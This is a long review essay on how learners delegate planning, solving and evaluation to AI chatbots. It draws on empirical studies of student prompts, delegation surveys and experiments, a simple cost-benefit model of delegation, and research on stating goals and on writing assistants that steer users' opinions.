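For a 2025 report, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 574,740 conversations about academic work, selected from a million conversations by users with university email addresses. In about 47% of the selected conversations, students asked directly for an answer or a finished piece of work, with little back-and-forth, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

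Anthropic also sorted the conversations using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to plan lessons and exams. The revised version lists six kinds of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The Decoder reports that creating accounted for 39.8% of the conversations and analysing for 30.2%.

These percentages describe the work that Claude did and don't show how much the students had worked out for themselves. Shakiba and Chaffey found this problem when they applied Bloom's taxonomy to their own students' prompts. One of their examples is a student who asks for help designing the data structure of a water rescue app. The request counts as creating whether the student has already worked out what the structure must contain or has left the whole problem to the AI. Similarly, Ruth, Omar and Kit all asked for a new essay, so all three conversations would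 count as creating, although only Ruth decided what the essay should do.

A large share of creating therefore shows that students ask for products that would take a lot of thought to make themselves, but not how much of that thought they had already done or whether they would have done it without Claude.

The 47% comes closer to measuring the student's part, but it has a similar weakness. If Ruth put her question and all her criteria into one long message and took the first draft, the conversation would look direct. Omar might exchange ten messages with the chatbot, asking each time for another version, without ever stating a criterion. Anthropic's later *AI fluency index* looked instead for particular user behaviours.

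Anthropic's sample is also unusual. Computer science accounted for 38.6% of the conversations, far more than its share of students. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, points out that the users were early adopters. Downes also suspects that some were teachers, because requests such as those for help teaching programming fundamentals sound more like lesson preparation than study.

### Counting prompts or counting tasks

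The 47% for Claude's users and the 15.8% for Sydney's students are not directly comparable. The studies used different definitions, and Anthropic counted conversations while Shakiba and Chaffey counted prompts. Handing over a whole task takes very few prompts, so delegation looks rarer when researchers count prompts than when they count tasks.

In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) followed 23 first-year students at an Israeli teacher-training college through three linear algebra assignments that required them to use a chatbot. The students submitted 59 conversations containing 429 mathematical prompts. Requests to solve a problem made up 26% of the prompts but appeared in 70% of the conversations. Conversations with only such requests had a median of two prompts, compared with 8.5 for those in which students mainly asked the chatbot to check their ideas.

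Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, found that nearly all students delegated work to AI. Students in an introductory Python course at Purdue University had a 50-minute class to program a number-guessing game, and they could use any chatbot. It was week 14, so they had already learned the programming the game required. The instructor gave them a partly written program to complete, hoping this would make a ready-made solution harder to use.

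Of the 146 students with usable records, 135 asked a chatbot for the complete solution at least once, and 119 submitted its code verbatim. Requests for a complete solution made up about 55% of prompts, based on a total of 339 from adding up the conversation lengths in Shao and colleagues' paper. The paper reports 28% of 662 prompts, but 662 is the number of labels they assigned, and one prompt could have several.

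They also traced how each conversation developed, and they distinguish eight trajectories. The most common, with 52 students, was to request the whole program once and submit it. Another 37 students kept requesting the whole program in different words. A group of 35 started with a complete solution and then worked backwards, pointing out errors and missing features or asking for particular parts again. Only five divided the task into steps first and requested the code for each step in turn. Ten wrote a program that had almost nothing in common with the chatbot's. (The counts for the eight trajectories add up to 157, more than the number of students, so they are approximate.)

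Purdue's students had less than an hour for a task with one obvious product, while Sydney's had a semester for a project that involved many decisions. Given these differences, the gap between the two courses is unsurprising, and neither figure describes students in general.

### From the goal to the final check

In 55 of Kontorovich and Wallach's 59 conversations, the students took the teacher's problem as their goal and kept to it throughout. The other four began with mathematics of the student's own choosing. One assignment asked whether a nonzero 3×2 matrix and a nonzero 2×3 matrix can have a product of zero. Before turning to this problem, a student whom the researchers call Maya set small goals of her own, asking whether any two matrices can be multiplied and then whether a diagonal matrix times a general one stays diagonal.

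Few students in either course said much about what a good answer would look like. Only 12% of the mathematics prompts mentioned a standard, often just that the answer should be "clear" or "simple". In the Python class, only 14 students described any part of the task in their own words. Most pasted in the instructor's materials.

Students seem to hand over planning readily when the task is open-ended. *Exploring Students’ Self-Regulated Learning with AI*, a conference poster, describes screen recordings of students who designed lessons with ChatGPT. They often asked it for the first plan, and they relied directly on its output even after evaluating it.

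Students may also hand over reading while continuing to write. TUM's *Latest publication in international peer reviewed journal Learning Letters* describes an experiment in which 30 university students had 45 minutes to read several texts and write an essay. They could use a chatbot, and 73% did, mainly to find information. Some had it summarise the texts and pick out the key points, and students who used it longer tended to spend less time reading. The users' essays scored higher than the non-users', but the students chose whether to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

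Monitoring is harder to classify. In 27.5% of prompts in the mathematics course, students asked the chatbot to judge an idea or solution they had already produced. These students did the solving themselves and handed over part of the checking. *Scaffold or shortcut?* (2026) used surveys and interviews to study the same step among 267 postgraduates in information technology. Some students used AI to clarify their goals, check their understanding and reflect on their progress, while others left the monitoring and evaluation to it.

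Both kinds of student might type the same message, such as "Is this right?", but they differ in whether they have formed a view first and in what they do with the answer. For *Student Agency and Self-Regulated Learning in Students’ Use of Generative AI*, Freire, Rodríguez Enriquez and Curione interviewed a health science student who would ask ChatGPT about a concept and then ask, "So, is it like this?" That student had to form an explanation before the chatbot could confirm it.

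To examine the final check, *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) used the ratings that students gave each of the 962 outputs in the Sydney journals. The students rated 82.2% as perfect, found minor flaws in 17.3% and reported serious errors in only 0.5%. They described intervening on 172 occasions.

In 74.4% of these interventions, the problem was output that was too generic, too complicated, outside the project's scope or otherwise unsuited to the task. Only 16.9% involved an error. Among the interventions that Shakiba and Chaffey could classify, students edited the output themselves in 51%, changed their instructions in 28%, asked for clarification in 13% and rejected the output in 7%. So these beginners could often tell that the output didn't suit their project, even though they seldom stated the project's constraints in their requests.

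Nobody checked whether the outputs that students called "perfect" were. Students also had a reason to choose that rating, because they had to write about an intervention only if they had reported a flaw. A student who adapted an output to suit the project but saw nothing wrong with it would not have had to mention the change.

### What a submission hides

Teachers usually see only the finished work. To test how much they can learn from it, Kontorovich and Wallach compared each chatbot conversation with the solution the student submitted. In 53 of 59 cases, the student had copied the chatbot's answer or revised it only slightly. Many of the revisions repaired formulas that the right-to-left Hebrew layout had scrambled. Judging by the submissions alone, nearly all the students had left the mathematics to the chatbot.

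In 30 of the 59 conversations, students mainly asked for explanations or for a judgement of their ideas, but 27 of those 30 still ended in a submission that stayed close to the chatbot's answer. One student, whom the researchers call Hanna, had to prove or disprove that any square matrix is the sum of an upper triangular and a lower triangular matrix. She asked what "matrix decomposition" meant, then about another term in the reply, and asked the chatbot to check a conjecture of her own. Then she asked for a solution and submitted something very close to it.

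Submissions gave some indication of how students had used the chatbot. Nine of the 17 students who had mainly asked it to solve the problem submitted its answer unchanged, compared with one of the 16 whose conversations involved a substantial amount of checking. Kontorovich and Wallach acknowledge that understanding could explain both the checking and the revising, because a student who follows the mathematics has more ideas to check and more reason to revise the chatbot's answer.

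They conclude that researchers should ask which parts a student handed over, and ask this separately for the conversation and the write-up. Hanna did some of the exploring herself and handed over the solving and most of the writing. If the assignment was meant to practise writing proofs, she skipped the most important part.

Marks alone can also mislead teachers about which students need help. In the Python class, students who requested the whole program once and submitted it had a median score of 113 out of 130, while those who wrote their own code had a median of 103.

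The students also worked differently depending on the assignment. Of the 15 who completed all three mathematics tasks, ten changed the kind of request they made most often. Requests to check an idea fell from 33% of prompts in the first task to 13% in the third, in which students had to explain a proof the teacher had given them. They had fewer ideas of their own to check, and the chatbot's explanation was already the kind of text they had to hand in. However, the tasks came in a fixed order and covered different mathematics, so the design of the third task may not be the cause.

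### What a prompt hides

A prompt records what a student asked for, but not why. Kontorovich and Wallach point out that a student who asks for an explanation of a term may have noticed a gap in her understanding, may be following the teacher's instructions, or may want a paragraph to submit. The students in their study knew that the teacher would read the conversations, so they may have asked some of the questions to make a good impression.

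Shakiba and Chaffey used only the text of the prompts, so their analysis misses thinking done away from the screen. A Sydney student might spend an hour sketching the app on paper and then type "make a table for incidents", and the prompt would still count as requesting a component. The journals did not include attachments, so even a carefully drawn diagram that a student uploaded would not count unless the prompt explained what it contained or why it mattered.

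The coding can also give students too much credit. Shakiba and Chaffey attributed content to the student if it went beyond the course materials, so they could have credited a student with a list of requirements that a teammate or another chatbot wrote. As more students use one AI system to write instructions for another, a detailed prompt will become weaker evidence that a person thought about the details.

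Students also don't declare all their AI use. In Sydney, 40 of 145 students reported no AI use during a course that permitted it and taught it. That may be accurate, but in a March 2025 survey of almost 700 Irish students, cited by Kontorovich and Wallach, 91% said they used generative AI for mathematics. The number of prompts in the Sydney journals also fell from 187 in week 4 to between 58 and 75 a week from week 8, which could mean that students used less AI or got tired of keeping journals. Shakiba and Chaffey suspect that students were especially likely to leave out conversations in which they had delegated everything, so they warn against treating 15.8% as the true rate of delegation.

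Company logs avoid this problem because students don't choose which conversations to include. But Anthropic can't see what a student does with an answer, or whether the student also uses ChatGPT.

Interviews can recover some of the missing reasoning, but they depend on memory and on who takes part. Freire and colleagues chose 24 students who had passed their course on the first attempt and ranked in the top 40% of their year. Twenty-two of them brought up generative AI without being asked about it directly. They described asking for practice questions without the answers, comparing explanations with their notes and refusing to use AI in exams. These accounts show that students can use a chatbot while keeping the main decisions for themselves, but not how many do. A student who works like Kit would have been less likely to qualify for the study and, if he had qualified, less likely to describe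 his habits frankly.

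## Why do people hand over some decisions and keep others?

Omar could have come up with his own essay question. Whether he does depends on how good he expects his question and the chatbot's to be, how much effort each option takes and how much he cares about the result. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on AI explanations and metacognition, treats handing a task to an AI system as a metacognitive "control decision", psychologists' term for acting on a judgement about one's own thinking. A person who misjudges what they can do is therefore likely to delegate the wrong things.

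### A rule for one decision

Let V be the value of succeeding at a task. The chance of success is p(self) if the learner does it and p(AI) if the AI does it, and c(self) and c(AI) are the effort that each option costs the learner. L is the value of what the learner would learn by doing the task. As an illustration, a simple rule would be to delegate if

p(AI)·V − c(AI) > p(self)·V + L − c(self)

Suppose a good essay question is worth 10 points to Omar. If he looks for one himself, he has a 60% chance of finding it, and the search takes 4 points of effort. If he asks the chatbot, the chance is 90% and asking takes 1 point of effort. Looking for a question himself also gives him practice at choosing historical questions, which is worth 8 points.

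| How Omar calculates | Finding the question himself | Asking the chatbot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He counts everything correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 8 − 4 = 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | Himself |
| He ignores what he would learn | 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | Chatbot |
| He counts the learning but puts his own chance at 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 + 8 − 4 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | Chatbot |

Omar's best choice is to find his own question, but either mistake would lead him to delegate the task. With these numbers, delegating looks better to him whenever he estimates his own chance at below 0.4. Overrating the chatbot would not be enough by itself, because even a perfect chatbot would score only 9.

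Higher stakes can favour delegation. If a good question were worth 20 points, delegating would score 17 and keeping the task would score 16, because the chatbot's better chance of success would count for more while the value of the practice stayed the same. This may partly explain why the students whom Cui and colleagues studied replaced their own thinking much more often when they were working for grades. The Sydney journals showed no clear sign that deadlines had a similar effect, though one might expect them to, since they make effort harder to spare.

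The rule leaves out anything Omar learns by reworking what the chatbot gives him. It treats L as fixed, although someone who might well fail usually has more to learn than someone who is certain to succeed. It also adds up benefits that arrive at different times. Asking the chatbot saves Omar effort today, while the practice helps him in a later essay or exam. A student who cares mainly about today will behave as though L were close to zero.

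### What people say they would delegate

The terms of the rule roughly match four factors that Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* to explain which tasks people want to hand to AI.

| Factor | What it covers | Closest terms in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoying the task, wanting to master it, finding it valuable | L and V |
| Difficulty | The effort, expertise, creativity and social skill required, and confidence in one's own ability | c(self) and p(self) |
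| Risk | The chance of failure, the harm it would do, and whether someone must answer for it | V and p(self) |
| Trust | Whether the AI is capable, can explain itself and acts in the person's interest | p(AI) |

Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from American online workers, each about one of 100 tasks. In half the responses, people considered doing the task themselves, and in the other half they considered asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Respondents chose among four arrangements, from no AI to full automation, and most often wanted a person to lead and the AI to assist. When Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task, full automation was not the average preference for any of them.

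Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for tasks that people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. People were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skills or creativity. Risk and motivation had no significant correlation with delegation. The survey item closest to L, which asked whether respondents wanted to learn to master the task rather than just complete it, had no significant correlation either. For tasks that people would do themselves, confidence in their own ability also made no significant difference.

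These respondents therefore seem to have thought more about the AI than about themselves. But a correlation across 100 very different tasks can hide a factor that matters for some of them. Respondents wanted more control over reading their child a bedtime story than over scheduling an important meeting, although they saw less risk in the story. Lubars and Tan attribute this to motivation, which was much higher for the story. Only about five people rated each of these tasks, so the comparison only illustrates the idea.

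Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026) asked a similar question about AI agents that can complete whole tasks. Their 289 American respondents, all of whom had used AI, considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Learning and skill development averaged 2.26, slightly below travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and well above mental health (1.51). Respondents ruled out AI entirely in only 9.7% of their answers about learning, the lowest share for any area.

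People seemed happy to automate their own education, but much depends on what they imagined the AI doing. One respondent wanted a language-learning system to adapt to their level and track their progress. They would hand over planning and monitoring but still practise the language themselves.

Trust mattered a great deal in this survey too. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a preference for about 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, but only by 0.08 points for each point of worry. Concern about privacy had no independent association with how much automation people wanted. Wheeler and colleagues did not ask what respondents would learn by doing a task themselves, so their results can't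 show how much weight people give to L.

The study concludes that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. The respondents' written answers support only part of this. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide. The others may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it. People who wanted no AI involvement were not asked this question, so the answers leave out the most reluctant respondents.

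Both surveys recorded stated preferences about imagined situations, and people may act differently when they have work to do. Lubars and Tan's respondents seldom wanted an AI to do everything, yet nearly all the Python students at Purdue asked a chatbot for the complete program at least once. The two groups answered in different years and faced different tasks, but effort may also matter, since it is easy to say in a survey that one would rather stay in charge, and writing the program takes most of a class.

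### Misjudging one's own ability

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked online workers to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. Workers were paid for each correct label, so those who could hand any photograph to an image-recognition system had good reason to delegate well. They knew how accurate the system was overall but didn't see its answers.

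Workers who could not delegate labelled 71.7% of the photographs correctly, and the AI working alone labelled 77%. Workers who could delegate reached 74%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than delegating everything. Fügener and colleagues then used another group's answers to calculate what would happen if the AI delegated instead, passing a photograph to a person whenever its confidence fell below average human accuracy. This arrangement would have reached 87%, so people and the AI had different strengths that could be combined.

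The workers weren't avoiding the AI out of dislike. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues advised some of them to delegate every photograph they weren't certain about. These workers delegated 34% of the photographs, while those who got no advice delegated 13%. But the advised workers labelled 76.7% correctly and the others 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The advice didn't help much because the workers often could not tell which photographs they would get wrong. Their certainty was a useful guide overall. Of the photographs they kept, they labelled 87% correctly when they felt sure and only 43% when they felt least sure. But for difficult photographs, which fewer than 70% of people labelled correctly, average certainty was almost unrelated to accuracy. Fügener and colleagues say the workers lacked "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what one knows. In a further experiment,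 they showed workers the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph, but this made no significant difference to how much the workers delegated or how many photographs they got right.

Each photograph has one correct label and takes only a few seconds to classify. Omar has no correct answer to check his essay questions against, so he has even less to go on when he estimates his chance of finding a good one. In the example above, he also delegates too much, whereas the workers delegated less than the advice recommended. Using AI may distort his estimate further, because people can become overconfident after working with it.

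Someone who is paid for each photograph they label has little reason to get better at labelling, so it is sensible to advise them to label the photographs they are certain about and delegate the rest. The same advice could be bad for a learner, because she would practise only what she could already do and hand over everything she still had to learn.

### Acting or asking an agent

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks in a website management program, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group could use only the menus and buttons. A second could also ask an AI agent to do the task, and a third had the same choice but was told to use the agent as much as possible.

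Dizon and colleagues expected students to keep the riskier operations for themselves, but they found no significant link between the type of operation and use of the agent. Students sent the agent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, about the same as for looking something up, and 0.25 per update. However, the students were deleting records in a program built for the experiment, so they had little to lose. Dizon and colleagues also acknowledge that counting messages is a crude measure, because a careful student might delegate a deletion and then check the result.

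Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the agent. Some used it for many of the jobs and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it. In the Sydney study, differences between students accounted for only 32% of the variation in the tier of their prompts. The two figures measure different things, and the 16 website jobs were all short and simple, which left less room for the task to affect whether students used the agent. Dizon and colleagues suspect that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust.

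The agent saved effort but no measurable time. Students told to rely on it made about 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 10 for those without it, but the groups took about the same time. If people care about effort apart from time, some may delegate a job even when doing it themselves would be just as quick.

### Giving the AI a limited role

The website jobs offered students little worth learning. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed people on a task where understanding was more valuable. Sixteen students and professionals explained their thinking aloud as they tried to correct faulty queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. They had access to ChatGPT most of the time.

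Sullivan and colleagues sorted 136 of the participants' prompts by how much of the debugging they handed to ChatGPT. In 41%, participants wanted only to understand the query or the task. In 33%, they wanted help with a limited step, such as checking an idea of their own. In the remaining 26%, they asked ChatGPT to find the error, fix it or take over some other part of the work.

Some participants treated ChatGPT as a teaching assistant that should explain things without giving the answer, and others used it as a sounding board for their own reasoning. A few used it more like a calculator, pasting in the problem and asking for the solution.

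To keep ChatGPT in its role, some participants limited what they told it. One pasted only part of a query and wrote, "does this query do something wrong? just a small hint". In seven prompts, five of them from undergraduates, participants asked it not to give the answer. Of the 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, 33 contained nothing about what the query was meant to do or how the database was organised. Some of these omissions were probably accidental, since beginners may not know what information an AI needs.

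A student who withholds details to solve the problem herself may keep more of the important decisions than one who supplies them all and asks for a solution. This complicates the evidence from Sydney, where Shakiba and Chaffey placed prompts in higher tiers if they said more about the student's project.

The participants' explanations include several of the rule's considerations. One undergraduate reported learning "a lot less" after turning to ChatGPT too early. An experienced professional didn't want to give up all responsibility for the work. Another professional would normally paste the query into an AI and let it find the problem, because she was busy. A graduate student preferred to use ChatGPT as an aid to thinking, because he could not verify a ready-made solution. The rule has no separate term for this concern, but checking an answer takes effort, which raises c(AI).

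Some participants probably missed a correct answer because they kept more of the work themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 90–100% accuracy when Sullivan and colleagues tested it on the same queries, although results varied across queries and models. Participants with access to ChatGPT produced a correct solution in 23 of 43 attempts, each limited to 20 minutes. Some evidently cared about understanding the query as well as fixing it. Others may have underestimated the AI, such as the participant who gave it only "manageable tasks" because he didn't expect it to provide the full answer.

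Undergraduates delegated the least. About 58% of their prompts asked only for help with understanding, compared with 29% for graduate students and 32% for professionals. They used code from ChatGPT in 36% of their attempts, while graduate students did so in 93%. But the study included only five undergraduates and five graduate students, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. The participants also knew that researchers were recording them, and no grade depended on their answers, whereas the Purdue students, most of whom submitted a chatbot's code verbatim, were working for a score.

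### Trust that becomes routine

A person who has delegated a task many times may stop considering whether to delegate it. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied such habits in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, the survey of 299 science and engineering students that Li and Zheng cite. The students, from five North American universities, rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and how they usually thought about their work.

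Trust was closely associated with routine use. In the statistical model, students who scored one standard deviation higher on trust scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on use. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why things work. Neither experience with AI nor years at university significantly changed these relationships.

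Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more routinely, and that students who used AI more reported less reflection. They describe the confident students as particularly prone to disengage from thinking about their coursework. That description goes further than their analysis, which did not test whether the same amount of AI use has a worse effect on a confident student than on a hesitant one.

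Choudhuri and colleagues argue that delegation may be a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and rarely penalise shallow work right away. They also warn of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate a skill get worse at it and so have more reason to delegate it next time. Omar's example shows how this could happen. If lack of practice really reduced his chance of finding a good question from 0.6 to 0.3, delegation would score higher, by 8 to 7, and this time he would be right to choose it. But surveying each student only once can't show whether anyone's ability has declined.

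### Does AI make students avoid effort?

A team from two universities in Hong Kong and Monash University in Australia has tried to measure metacognitive laziness directly. According to AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a press release about the study, they adapted six items from an older questionnaire on avoiding schoolwork. For example, they changed an item about choosing easy options at school to avoid working too hard into one about turning to AI for assignments to avoid thinking too hard.

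The team gave this Metacognitive Laziness Scale to 144 undergraduates in nursing, medicine, social work and other health-related subjects at a Hong Kong university. Students with higher scores reported more disaffection, meaning they withdrew from their studies or felt negative about them. Scores on the scale had no meaningful relationship with engagement.

The items measure a habit and its motive together. A student who uses AI every day to test her understanding should get a low score, and so should one who avoids thinking by copying from a friend. The scale may therefore identify students who use AI to avoid effort, but it doesn't measure how much students use AI. The sample item is also about thinking in general, so agreeing with it doesn't show whether a student delegates planning, monitoring or evaluation.

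The study was cross-sectional, meaning that the team measured everything at about the same time. The team acknowledges that it therefore can't tell whether using AI made students avoid effort or whether students who already avoided effort found AI a convenient way to do it. A dull or overloaded course could also produce both the avoidance and the disaffection. The original questionnaire dates from 2004, so students were avoiding schoolwork long before they had chatbots.

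Choudhuri and colleagues' results have the same limitation. In their model, trust leads to use and use leads to less reflection, but they chose that order based on theory. Students who seldom reflect may instead find more uses for a chatbot.

Following students over time would help. If a researcher measured avoidance in September, before a group of students had used AI, their later use could not have caused those scores. The researcher could then see whether the most avoidant students went on to use AI the most, and whether avoidance rose among those who used it. Even then, something else, such as a difficult year at home, might lead a student both to use more AI and to avoid more work. To rule that out, the researcher would have to assign access to the AI at random.

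## Can learners say what they want before they see an answer?

A learner who has good reason to delegate a task still has to tell the AI system what she wants. Few of the students in Sydney or Israel said what requirements a good answer had to meet. Some may not have bothered, but others may not have known the requirements until they saw an answer.

### What a prompt demands

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) compare a person who prompts a chatbot to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know the goal, divide up the work, explain it and judge the results. They call the need for this kind of self-monitoring "metacognitive demand" and distinguish it from the total mental effort of a task. For example, typing a long request takes effort, but deciding what it should say also takes metacognition.

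Knowing one's own goal is harder than it sounds, because people can do most work without spelling it out. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking, but may have to tell a chatbot who the reader is. They may also have to break the job into parts, such as combining notes, cutting the result to two paragraphs and then adjusting the tone.

Putting what they want into words is a further skill for learners. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which writers found it much harder to give an AI explicit instructions than to let it work from text they had written. To give instructions, they had to stop thinking about their argument and think about the AI.

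If the result is poor, the user has to work out why. Her prompt may have been vague, in which case she should rewrite it. The task may be beyond the model, in which case she should do it herself. Or the model may have given a worse answer than it usually gives to that prompt, in which case she should try again. People often get this wrong. In another study that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, people with no expertise in prompting tried to improve a chatbot by changing its instructions. They drew firm conclusions from a few attempts and avoided effective techniques even after the interviewer had demonstrated them.

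This account relies on studies of models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models probably need less careful wording, but if a student doesn't say what she wants a study plan for, they still have to guess or ask. Better models may even make it harder for her to notice the omission, because a polished answer based on a guess reveals it less clearly than an early chatbot's misunderstanding did.

### The gulf of envisioning

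Software designers have long worked with two gaps that Donald Norman described in 1988. A user faces the gulf of execution when she can't work out how to make a system do what she wants, and the gulf of evaluation when she can't interpret what it has done. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that language models add a third, the "gulf of envisioning", which is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model could produce.

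Their example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The model can't know that Taylor is the user's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, or that the toast should last five minutes and mention golf. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into three gaps:

- **The capability gap:** the user doesn't know how to turn the goal into a task for the model. For instance, someone who wants a two-page text cut to one page may not know which details should survive.
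- **The instruction gap:** she can't find the words that will get the model to do it.
- **The intentionality gap:** she has no clear idea of what the result should be like, so she can't judge the one she gets.

The intentionality gap matters most for learners, because better wording can't close it. People who write a toast themselves work out which stories about Taylor they want to tell as they plan it. Someone who asks for a finished toast has to judge it without the standard she would have formed by planning, so she may be unable to say whether the AI could do better, or how. Omar was in this position when he judged an essay on a question he hadn't chosen.

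Subramonyam and colleagues also warn of fixation, the tendency to stick with the first solution one sees and make small improvements to it. They expect people with less developed intentions to fixate more, which would be a problem for beginners. They base this on older research about human problem solving and did not test it with a language model.

Skipping the planning is often sensible. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that a user who would accept any decent toast may not need to envision one first. But newer models have not solved the problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the gulf of envisioning a core challenge, and says that addressing it will require both better interfaces and models that understand their users better.

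### Criteria that come from the outputs

Even experts can't always set all their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models. The professionals judged how well a model had picked out names from social media posts, marking outputs as good or bad, and chose criteria for software that would check the rest automatically.

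Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to rate outputs, but had to start rating before they could work out what those criteria were. The researchers call this "criteria drift". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," and some went back and changed earlier ratings. The researchers compare them to teachers who revise a marking guide as they discover what mistakes a class has made.

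Participants added new criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model was doing. Two people began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs failed this test, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Adding a criterion makes the standard more complete, but relaxing one may just bring it into line with whatever the AI delivers. Relaxing a criterion is a good decision if the original rule was too strict, but a learner can make exactly the same change whether she has learned something about the task or lowered her expectations.

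The software could also suggest criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleased that its suggestions reflected what they wanted. One said that it cured writer's block. But the study didn't require them to write their own lists first, so we can't tell whether they recognised criteria they already held or adopted ones that sounded right. The participants were experienced professionals, and a student with weaker standards would presumably find it even harder to tell the difference.

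Researchers now often assume that people work out their goals during a conversation. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises earlier work to this effect, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) cites criteria drift as a reason not to make users state all their criteria in advance. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) presents a formal model in which the user has a set of requirements at each point in a conversation and can ask only for things in that set. An AI's reply can refine the set by asking about a missing detail or by showing an example that contains it. If the reply does neither, the set stays the same.

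This model describes how a person might read a solemn toast and discover that she wants a funny one. But it treats every change as a refinement of what she already wanted, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI's reply gave her a different goal.

Seeing outputs doesn't always lead people to new criteria, either. *OnGoal* (2025), a study of a tool for tracking goals during a chat, reports that people without the tool checked follow-up replies only against their original request and overlooked missing goals that their first prompt hadn't stated. The tool's highlighting helped its users see where a reply fell short. Shankar's participants may have noticed new kinds of mistakes more easily because they judged many outputs in a row, rather than successive versions of one text.

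### One study plan, two outcomes

Nadia, the 15-year-old with the AI tutor, has a mathematics exam in three weeks. She asks a chatbot for a study plan and gives no further details. It proposes an hour every evening, divided equally among nine chapters.

Suppose the equal division reminds her of her last test, in which she lost most of her marks on word problems. In her second message, she asks for more time on those. The new plan has her read worked solutions, and she realises that she can already follow a solution but can't turn the text of a problem into an equation. In her third message, she asks for a nightly exercise in which she writes equations for unfamiliar problems without solving them, plus a mixed test every Saturday. She might not have found this precise goal without two unsatisfactory plans to react to.

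Now suppose she sends the same first message while vaguely hoping to understand word problems at last. The plan looks professional, so she starts adjusting it. In her second message, she asks the chatbot to keep Tuesdays free for football, and in her third, she asks for 45-minute sessions and boxes to tick. The chatbot makes every change. By now, the plan's goal of ticking off nine chapters has replaced her own. Word problems get about two evenings, although she never decided that they mattered less.

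In both cases, Nadia sends three messages, makes two rounds of changes and gets what she asked for, so counting her revisions would show no difference between them.

She may also need to try a plan before she knows what she wants from it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a two-week study, eight people rated a language model's answers and reassessed them about 44 hours later, on average. Some changed their ratings after acting on the advice, and one gave a recipe as an example. The study is too small to show how common such changes are, but Nadia would probably learn more about her plan from using it for two evenings than from a fourth message.

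### Suggestions that steer the writer

People can take on an AI's direction without noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side or the other. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and shifted those they gave in a survey afterwards.

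In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written on the same topic with a similar assistant, replaying each person's session to jog their memory, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, so writers who had stopped to think found themselves reading instead. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought about the topic.

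Agreeing with a suggested idea is much easier than coming up with one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed afterwards that they had moved away from a neutral position, but didn't mind because they could always take the text back. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject any suggestion. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them, which is close to Kong's worry that AI can shape a person's intention before they have formed one.

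The suggestions also influenced what people wrote in their own words. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared anywhere in the essay were about four times as high. The odds that it appeared in text the writer had typed without accepting a suggestion were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link could exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. Someone who starts writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. But that can't easily explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about harms and people with the positive one wrote more about benefits.

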